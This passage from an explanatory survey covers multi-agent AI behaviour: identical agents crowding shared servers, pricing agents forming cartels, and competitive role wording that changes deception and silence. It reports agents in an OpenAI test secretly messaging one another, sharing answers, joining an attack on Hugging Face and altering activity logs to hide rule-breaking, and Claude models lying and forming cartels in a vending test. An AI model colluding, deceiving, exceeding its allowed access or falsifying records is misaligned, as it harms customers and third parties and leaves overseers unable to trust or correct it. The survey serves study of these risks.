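Agents that run on the same model with the same context tend to act alike. For example, many of the game-building agents chose the same branch name. This causes problems when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

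Asking for the resource more often may help one agent if the others hold back, but when every agent does so, nearly all the requests are wasted. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

Copies of a model often give the same answer even when they are rewarded for giving different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. When the instructions rewarded two players for answering differently, two copies of a model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two people. Mentioning that the other player was an identical copy had little effect. Pairs of different models gave the same answer less often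 than pairs of copies.

The same tendency can leave capacity idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one last chance to get a job done before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A had been out of service, but all nine agents saw a correct record that it was working again. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

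min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Sending seven jobs to A and two to B completes eight, while sending all nine to A completes six. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent that made a choice picked A, and the groups completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents tended to choose B, the smaller server, and their groups completed 4.9. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth is also better off choosing B, where it is certain to succeed, than A, where its chance is six in nine.

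Because the nine agents had identical text and couldn't see each other's choices, their best strategy was for each to pick A at random with a probability of about 0.74. They would then complete 7.4 jobs on average.

Telling the agents that nine of them were competing didn't change what Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Giving them random numbers, with no instructions for using them, helped some models. When each agent got a different number, completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, Sol's completed jobs fell to 5.1, because the whole group reacted to it in the same way. Haiku chose A whatever the numbers were.

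Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. The tested models lost nothing by all choosing A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when they had a second chance to submit.

Asking agents to anticipate one another can fail for the same reason. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads every day. Travel took 20 + 80 × *s* minutes, where *s* is the share of drivers on that road, so every trip took 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. With a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents avoided the road named in the tip, and the average rose to 95 minutes. A driver on the crowded road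 could have saved over an hour by being the only one to switch.

Trips were shorter on average when only some agents got the warning than when all or none did. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 65 minutes when five got the warning, 71 when none did and 95 when all did. Agents without the warning saw only the previous day's travel times. Groups of people stayed close to an even split between the roads even when everyone got the warning. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

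A better model can lose its advantage when many competitors use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a repeated game in which players pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. Suppose weaker agents favour one side, choosing it with probability ½ + *e*, and stronger agents notice this and choose the other side with probability *q*. If a share *f* of the players are strong, the favoured side's expected lead per player is

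2*e*(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*.

When this value is positive, the strong agents tend to be on the smaller side and win. With *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, the value reaches zero when *f* is one quarter. Beyond that point, the strong agents crowd each other out unless they find a way to split up.

In a small trial with 11 players, a single agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight and uncertain advantage over ten agents on the weaker Flash-Lite. When two or three of the players were Pro agents, they had no advantage, and when six were, they did worse than their weaker opponents. Private random numbers didn't restore the advantage, because the agents seldom based their choices on them.

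Giving agents a complete rule for using the numbers is more reliable than hoping they will use them. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and averaged 7.46 completed jobs. They still fell short of eight because the share of agents that drew a low number varied by chance. Filling both servers every time would require a scheduler that accounts for the jobs it has already placed.

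## Collusion between agents that should compete

The agents that crowded onto one server would have finished more jobs if they had coordinated. Coordination also benefits rival sellers, but it harms their customers.

### When undercutting stops paying

The standard model of price competition is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose three shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. In each round, 90 customers want one unit each and will pay up to 16. They buy from the cheapest shop and split equally if shops tie for the lowest price.

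| Prices in one round | First shop's profit | Profit of each other shop |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge 16 | 180 | 180 |
| The first charges 15.99, the others 16 | 539 | 0 |
| All three charge 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first shop triples its profit by charging a penny less. Every shop has the same incentive to undercut the others at any price noticeably above 10, so if they compete only once, the price falls to about 10.

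Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, and everyone charges 10 forever once anyone has undercut. As before, *d* is the weight a seller gives to the next round, which economists call the discount factor. Holding the price at 16 is worth 180/(1 − *d*), while undercutting earns almost 540 once and nothing afterwards, so holding is at least as good when *d* is two thirds or more.

If *n* sellers all keep the price high, each gets 1/*n* of the profit each round, while a seller that undercuts the others gets nearly all of it, but only once. The condition becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, so *d* must be at least one half with two sellers and seven eighths with eight. The profit per customer cancels out, so a price of 12 can last under the same condition as a price of 16. The model shows when sellers can sustain a high price but doesn't determine which price they will choose, and sellers that can't communicate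 may struggle to settle on one.

In most experiments with AI agents, the products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller attracts many customers but not all of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four such sellers and a cost of 1. The competitive price there is 1.33, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can charge 1.60 and raise its profit by about three quarters. The monopoly price can last in this market if *d* is at least about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical products. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain in these experiments than in the textbook case.

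### Explicit agreements and silent ones

Collusion is explicit when sellers tell each other what they will charge. It is tacit when they exchange no messages and each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same. Tacit collusion can hurt customers just as much, but it is much harder to prosecute because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

Anthropic reports both kinds from its 2026 experiments. Three to eight agents sold a product at the same wholesale cost of 10, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to discuss who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors, the lowest prices any of them would charge.

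Without the channel, the agents read a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching is weaker evidence than an agreement, since sellers of identical products would also charge the same price under full competition. That price would be close to 10, so the further the matched price stays above cost, the stronger the evidence of collusion.

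Agents that think alike can also give up on cooperation together. Anthropic let agents talk to each other and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma like that of the shared database. They all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Over eight rounds, the agents submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The agents were told to maximise profit over the session. They had an optional chat and no instructions about what to use it for.

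All 13 models formed cartels in some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns making the winning offer and asked one another to sit out a round. OpenAI's o3 rated the evidence of illegal conduct in the logs out of ten. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

These scores measure what the agents did and are only weak evidence of how much extra the buyers paid. o3, which assigned the scores, was also one of the models tested. It gave some of its highest scores to games where sellers couldn't message each other and a seller arranged a trade with a buyer. That is ordinary bargaining in most markets, but here it let the pair get around a sealed auction.

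The wording of the role may also have raised the rates. The prompt described each agent as solely an execution algorithm and placed risk checks outside its mandate, which gave it little reason to ask whether a price agreement was legal. A plain instruction to make a profit might have produced lower rates.

### One sentence in the instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the early experiment on the wording of agents' instructions. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't suggest collusion. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

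Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions, both of which told the agent to explore different strategies and maximise long-run profit. The "profit" version added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" version allowed for risky or aggressive options and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

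Each version had 21 runs. The undercutting version's prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit version produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and near-monopoly profits. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds.

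| Model | Profit version | Undercutting version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Well above 1.69 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.79 | Not run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.73 | 1.40 |

The effect of wording also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1, though these averages come from only seven runs per version. The model did not overcharge under every wording, since 1.40 is below the competitive price.

When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either version whether a lower price usually sells more, all of them answered yes, so the undercutting version didn't teach them anything new. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents focused on. Agents with the profit version wrote more about keeping prices steady and avoiding price wars, while those with the undercutting version wrote more about undercutting and experimenting.

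To test whether these thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished games, replaced the notes an agent had written to itself between rounds with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

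Fear of price wars therefore raises prices, though the measured effect is small. Even with the undercutting version of the note, GPT-4's prices were 0.22 above the competitive level. The experiment changed only one note in one round, so it may understate the effect of 300 rounds of such notes.

The agents appear to have been wary of price wars but retaliated only weakly against lower prices. With the profit version, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's next price was on average only about 0.01 lower, whereas retaliation in the Bertrand model is total. Garra found a stronger response in DeepSeek-V3.1, but mainly with the undercutting version, where prices were lower. Reluctance to cut prices first may explain more of these high prices than the textbook threat of retaliation.

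A shop owner could adopt such an agent in good faith. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and its answer was no. Tuning an agent's instructions may increase the risk. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic process that repeatedly revised the instructions of pricing agents. With the revised instructions, the agents colluded more stably, including in new markets. A firm that keeps whichever wording earns the most could therefore select for collusion without asking for it.

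### Rivals that differ

The competing agents in the experiments by Garra and by Fish and colleagues were copies of one model, but real competitors may buy different models, give them different goals and see different data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such differences often break up collusion. Their patient agents aimed for long-run profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the short-sighted ones for immediate profit. Most of the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

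| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One patient agent on the 32-billion model, one on a 14-billion model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

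The five agents selling identical products didn't settle on a high price within 1,000 rounds, even though their discount factor was well above the 0.8 that five such sellers need, in theory, to sustain collusion. Their written reasoning became more defensive as the number of sellers grew, which suggests that the main obstacle was predicting what so many rivals would do.

The result for short-sighted agents fits the theory better than the result of an earlier test by Fish and colleagues. They told agents given the undercutting version that earlier profit is always preferable. Prices barely changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The instruction may have been too weak because it expressed only a mild preference for early profit, or any mention of the future may lead an agent to think about it.

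Lee tested mixing models more directly, using the cheapest models from four developers in the four-seller market. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. In the table, 0 per cent is competitive profit and 100 per cent is monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
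| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

Despite its negative figure, GPT-5 nano charged high prices. They averaged 2.62, which was so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. A regulator that looked only at profits would miss the overpricing.

Overall, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets where all agents used the same model. Among the markets without a pair of GPT agents, the one with one agent of each model was the least collusive, but its drop could be due to chance after accounting for the seven mixtures that Lee compared. Which models took part mattered more than how many. Gemini agents opened at a price of exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude agents at 2.50. Both usually cut their prices during the first 30 rounds,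 but Gemini agents settled at a higher price.

After that, both models mostly left their prices alone. When a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. As with GPT-4, prices stayed high more because of inertia than because the models punished undercutting. In four Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00 throughout. All four sellers earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

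Some rivals earned more than the agent that kept prices high. Where models shared a market, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. Gemini's rivals priced a few cents below it and took its customers. Fish and colleagues saw the same pattern when they paired agents given different versions of their instructions. The agent with the profit version charged more, and its rival earned more. A law that punishes whoever raises the price could therefore miss the firms that benefit.

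Using different models therefore does not reliably protect against collusion. There is better evidence that differences in goals, data and kinds of algorithm do, but it comes mainly from one study with ten runs per condition.

### Bans, penalties and new competitors

Telling agents not to collude has had very different effects. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. With a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 29 per cent less, which is close to cost. Garra warned agents with the profit version that someone was monitoring the market, and their average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, still above the competitive level.

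*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban on collusion had almost no effect. Pairs of agents decided how much of each product to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without the ban and in 44 per cent with it.

The models and wordings differed, so it's hard to say why. A ban may be easier to follow when an agent sets prices, because it can just charge less. An agent that concentrates on the product it makes most cheaply may not recognise this as dividing the market. The strong result from Keppo and colleagues rests on five runs per condition, and prices near cost suggest that the agents overreacted instead of competing normally. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to add such a ban, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

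Penalties worked more consistently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added software that monitored public market figures, issued warnings, fined firms between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profit and suspended repeat offenders. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent. The software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so knowing the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. It also monitored the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so part of the improvement may be agents learning to avoid those signs. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, though some of that may be due to the fines.

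Garra's hidden penalty used software to reduce each agent's profit by an amount that grew the longer and further prices stayed above the competitive level. With this penalty, the average price fell to 1.51, although the agents' notes showed no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 lowered the average to 1.33. That was below the competitive price for a market with three sellers, so the effect was larger than an extra competitor alone should produce. Each remedy was tested in seven runs, so it is uncertain which lowers prices more.

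Training can also lead agents to collude. Anderson discusses Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run rival vending businesses. Claude models lied to others and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

### Collusion against the operator

Agents that belong to one operator can also collude by sharing answers when they should work separately or by hiding each other's mistakes. In the release team, the tester might approve the coder's work without running the checks, and the coder might do the same for the tester's scripts. Both would finish sooner, but the manager would see two approvals for unchecked work.

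The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. Agents then tried to alter their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules.

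This kind of collusion can be more stable than a cartel. A seller that breaks a price agreement gains at its partners' expense, so cartels depend on their members' patience or fear. If an operator scores each agent separately, an agent that shares an answer loses nothing and may get another answer in return. No agent has a reason to stop colluding unless it cares about the rules or expects a reward for reporting the others. The payoffs resemble those in the simulated company, where agents also lost nothing by sharing, but the OpenAI agents should not have shared.

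Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. One lesson Anderson draws from the incident is that a group of agents can do things its members couldn't do alone. Agents used techniques that others had posted, and some might have failed without them. Tests of single agents would not have measured this.

He also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, so he recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from another developer.

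It is less clear that the group corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. That may also be why there's no evidence that any agent reported the others or tried to stop them. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

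Anderson's most speculative lesson is that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a large goal needs help more. The OpenAI agents only partly fit this. They mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, but their aim stayed modest: to get test answers. They were persistent, though, and eventually set up another message board after OpenAI cleared the first without noticing what it was.

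Making agents compete for credit would give them a reason not to share answers, but Anderson points out that it would also encourage them to exaggerate their own contributions and hide useful work from teammates. Another model could grade their conduct, but if collusion still earns a high reward, training may teach the agents to conceal it from the grader.

### The same skill in different settings

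An operator may want agents to share a message board. Anthropic gave one to 45 agents and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. Agents running on Mythos Preview built their own tools, specialised, and found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the group's findings were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 findings were common to both, so the group found many flaws that the separate agents missed.

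In both this experiment and the Hugging Face incident, agents found peers, exchanged discoveries and built on them. The operator of the experiment had asked for this and benefited from it. In the Hugging Face incident, the tests were meant to measure what each agent could do alone, and another company suffered the break-in. Cooperation raises the joint payoff of the agents that take part, but it helps other people only if that payoff includes their interests. When the three shops charge 16 instead of 10, they gain a total of 540 per round, and their customers lose the same amount.

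An agent can't tell from the act of sharing alone whether it is cooperating or colluding. "Send information to agents who requested it" was a good rule in the simulated company, but if the pricing agents of two rival shops followed it, each could get the information it needs to keep prices high. A role definition therefore has to specify which agents are colleagues, what they may share and which work they must do independently.

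Even an agent with a clear role may have to overcome habits from training. OpenAI attributes its agents' deference to the group partly to training that also helps an agent drop its own plan when a legitimate lead reassigns it. Anderson expects developers to do more of this training as they prepare agents for larger jobs.

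## How goals and competitive wording in a role change behaviour

A role definition can state what an agent should achieve and which other agents are its colleagues, but the agent may not behave accordingly. Researchers test the effect of the wording by giving the same model the same task and changing only the role text.

Suppose the firm with the release team rewrites the tester's role. It could change the goal from helping the team ship a working update to finding more defects than any other agent. It could keep the goal but describe the coder as a rival instead of a colleague. Or it could add a persona, a description of who the agent is, such as "a meticulous engineer with twenty years of experience". Changing the goal changes what the tester counts as success, and calling the coder a rival changes what the tester expects from it. The persona doesn't explicitly change either. Many experiments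 change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which wording affected the agents' behaviour.

### A debate with one survivor

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, changed both the goal and the description of the other agents at the same time. Four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, worked on the same task over several rounds and saw one another's earlier answers. In the competitive version, their instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner and included the warning that the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". The instructions still made the task the first priority.

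A language model rated the answers for four behaviours: puffery (boasts that nobody can verify), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards opponents, and sycophancy (here, flattering the judge or the other agents). The competition score in the table combines these ratings. Factuality, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well an answer's claims matched evidence from a web search.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One survivor | One survivor, fair judge |
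|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Hard search questions: competition score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: competition score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: competition score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The competitive wording had much larger effects on the essays and research proposals, which have no single right answer, than on the search questions, where accuracy fell by only four percentage points. Most of the increase in competitive behaviour was puffery, followed by incendiary tone and aggressiveness. Agents writing essays drifted off the topic in 81 per cent of cases, up from 15, but in the research proposals they drifted slightly less than without the competitive wording.

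The fair judge was an extra agent that scored every answer on qualities such as correctness and clarity, and gave advice after each round. It reduced competitive behaviour in all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality, but it halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. Their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary debate with a judge, so it's unclear whether a judge would also hurt a team that wasn't competing.

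A biased judge, which praised its favourites whatever they wrote, made the debates less aggressive but led to much more flattery. When the agents voted on the worst answer instead, competitive behaviour fell about as much as it did with the fair judge. In later rounds, though, agents increasingly used their votes to criticise opponents in order to save themselves.

Ma and colleagues describe each agent's reward as a weighted sum of doing the task well and winning, much like Hao and colleagues' formula for an agent with mixed motives. The survival text is supposed to raise the weight on winning. Ma and colleagues didn't measure the weights, but the same text evidently affected some models more than others. In a larger group of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro competed the hardest and ChatGPT-4o the least.

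The agents' own explanations don't help much in finding the cause of their competitiveness. After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the result, and asked why it had competed so hard. o3 blamed the rules 7 per cent of the time when told it had won and 86 per cent when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 blamed them more often when told it had won (42 per cent) than when told it had lost (2 per cent).

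The experiment is good evidence that an extreme contest changes how agents write. It can't show whether the rivalry, the single prize or the threat of removal caused most of the change, or whether milder wording such as "try to give the best answer" would have a similar effect.

### Shared goals and planned silence

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment that changed a single sentence. Four GPT-5.4 agents were scouts for a settlement that used one unit each of food and water per round and died if either ran out. Each scout could see only the region it was in. Every round, it could send one public and one private message before it moved, gathered supplies, delivered them or stayed put.

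In some games, every scout had the goal "Ensure settlement survival." In others, every scout had the goal of finishing with more resources than any other agent. A third set of games mixed these two goals and gave one scout the neutral goal of visiting every region. Each arrangement was run for 50 games of ten rounds. Each agent took one turn per round, for a total of 6,000 turns across all the games.

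The scouts sent deceptive messages more often with the shared goal of survival (28.65 per cent of messages) than with the competitive goal (21.65 per cent) or mixed goals (19.31 per cent).

This comparison depends heavily on what counts as deception. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the experiment in full. Software compared each report with a log of what the sender had seen and counted it as deceptive if it claimed something that wasn't in the log, said that nothing had happened when something had, or used vague words such as "some" for a large amount.

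Under this rule, if one scout finds gold in the mines and tells another, who repeats it, the second scout's true report counts as a deceptive fabrication. Scouts whose goal is the settlement's survival have more reason to pass on news, so the rule may have inflated their rate in particular. But some of the false reports were invented. In the first round of a run with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, a scout with the survival goal saw no water in the forest but reported three units, although its goal gave it no reason to mislead. Shi attributes most false reports by scouts with this goal to a tendency to make up plausible details when uncertain, since their private plans showed no intention to deceive.

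The competitors also talked much less, which changes the comparison again.

| Measure | Survival goal | Mixed goals | Competitive goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive share of messages that could be checked | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception, including silence | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
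| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |

To adjust for opportunities to deceive, Shi divided the number of deceptive messages by agent-rounds instead of by total messages. By this measure, the scouts with the survival goal deceived almost three times as often as the competitors, whereas the rates per message differed by a factor of 1.3. But the adjustment counts silent rounds as honest, and the competitors often stayed silent on purpose.

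Shi identified deceptive silence from the private plan that each agent wrote before sending any messages. A second model read the plan and the labels that the software had given to the agent's messages. If the agent planned to withhold information and then sent nothing, the round counted as planned deception. Most planned deception was of this kind. The agent sent no deceptive message in 61 per cent of planned-deception rounds with the survival goal and 93 per cent with the competitive goal.

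Adding the last two rows of the table reverses the original ranking. Some form of deception occurred in 30.8 per cent of agent-rounds for competitors and 24.9 per cent for scouts with the shared survival goal. The goal therefore changed the form of deception more clearly than its total amount. Scouts with the shared goal reported more things they hadn't seen for themselves, while competitors withheld more of what they had seen.

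The count of silences may include scouts that had nothing useful to report, because the model that labelled plans as withholding didn't know what the agents had observed. The instructions also invited withholding by asking every agent to consider what was in its interest "to share or keep private". They told all the agents that they would be ranked by personal gold if the settlement survived, so even the scouts with the survival goal had a reason to compete.

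The evidence that a competitive goal makes agents communicate less is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how deception is defined. In the mixed games, the competitor always started in the fourth position and sent 2.5 messages per game. A scout in the same position sent 7.3 when every agent had the survival goal. Competitors spent 9 per cent of their actions delivering supplies to the settlement, compared with 17 per cent for scouts with the survival goal. But 47 of the 50 settlements with four competitors survived, so an operator who checked only for survival would have noticed little difference.

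The exact rates of deception are less certain. An appendix to the thesis gives 32.44 per cent for the survival goal and 17.51 per cent for the competitive one, apparently from an earlier version of the analysis. GPT-5.4-mini also deceived more often with the survival goal (29.75 per cent) than with the competitive one (25.12 per cent). Fabrication rose during the game whatever the goal, from 15 to 32 per cent of messages with the survival goal and from 8 to 41 per cent with the competitive one. Shi can't separate the effect of dwindling supplies from that of the approaching end of the game.

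Agents could stay silent only because the game's rules allowed it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues required agents to announce a move before making it, and planned deception took the form of false announcements. The payoffs also mattered a great deal. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announced move in a game where the group's result depends on its weakest contribution, but did so 62 per cent of the time in a game where one volunteer has to take a loss for everyone.

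### Personas that prescribe conduct

Some personas amount to instructions about how to behave. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had pairs of agents play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, and each had a private persona. A neutral agent tried to maximise its payoff, a benevolent one was not to deceive or exploit its partner, and a deceptive one was to mislead others for its own benefit. Software reversed one choice in ten at random, so a deceptive agent could pass off a betrayal as an accident.

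The deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, the neutral ones 1.1 per cent and the benevolent ones none. The high rate among the deceptive agents mostly shows that the model followed an explicit order to deceive. The benevolent persona could hardly improve on the neutral one, because the neutral agents already kept nearly all their promises. In HiddenBench, telling agents to be cooperative also made almost no difference.

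Whether deception benefited the deceiver depended on the game. Against a neutral partner, a deceptive agent earned an average of 1.69 per round, while a neutral agent earned 2.33. The deceiver's partner could stop cooperating to protect itself. In a second game, four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain while others harvested it. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, and each of the others earned 1.38. When the agents could not send messages, the gap was much smaller (3.76 and 2.14). The benevolent agents could not stop the deceiver from harvesting, and its reassuring messages made them easier to exploit.

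Other experiments also found that encouraging agents to deceive changes their behaviour more than their results. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents explicitly allowed to deceive did so more often but were no more successful. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) recorded 1,100 rounds of Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery by the other players. The impostor role made agents slightly more likely to offer explanations and denials. They mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies, and this rarely helped them win.

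### Personas and job titles that only describe

A persona that only describes an agent can still make it act differently from other copies of the same model. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game for ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

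Suppose the target is 500 and ten agents each say 40. The total is 400, which is too low, so they all go up to 60 and reach 600. If they then all go back to 40, the cycle can repeat forever. If only five of them had gone up to 60, the total would have been exactly 500. The group therefore needs its members to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona with details such as a name, an occupation and personal values, and 200 that combined personas with an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". Personas made the differences between agents more stable, and the added instruction strengthened this effect. The instruction also made the agents' behaviour more coordinated. With plain instructions or personas alone, the current guesses of three agents gave almost no information about the group's next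 error, but they clearly gave some when the instruction was added.

Even so, the share of groups that found the target didn't differ significantly between the three versions. A further analysis suggested that the combined wording helped a little by improving coordination, but the estimate was also compatible with no effect. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 did succeed more often with the added wording than without it. But Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned endlessly while trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

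The occupations probably contributed no expertise. One agent justified its guess by its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". Ranching doesn't help anyone guess the target, but the persona gives that agent a reason to choose a different number from its neighbour. Personas may therefore have worked much like the private random numbers that helped some agents divide themselves between two servers. Riedl didn't test the instruction without personas, so it's unclear whether it would help identical agents. In the road experiment, reminding identical agents about the others made nearly all of them switch to the same road.

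Job titles had little effect in the largest test of them. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. One version of the instructions only told agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and the third appointed the chief executive mentioned earlier. Agents made bad games under all three versions, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

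Model generation made a much clearer difference to how the agents worked. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that went into the game fell steeply as groups grew. Sonnet 5's agents got most of their changes accepted and also did substantial work on one another's files, whereas the agents of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept to their own.

This result doesn't prove that job titles have no effect. A modest improvement is hard to see when every game goes badly, and Anthropic published its coordination figures only as averages over the three versions. The agents also all had the same goal, whatever their titles. But the result agrees with what Pitre and colleagues found for explicit roles in debates. Newer models may gain little from assigned teams because they already divide the work themselves.

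### Warning agents about saboteurs

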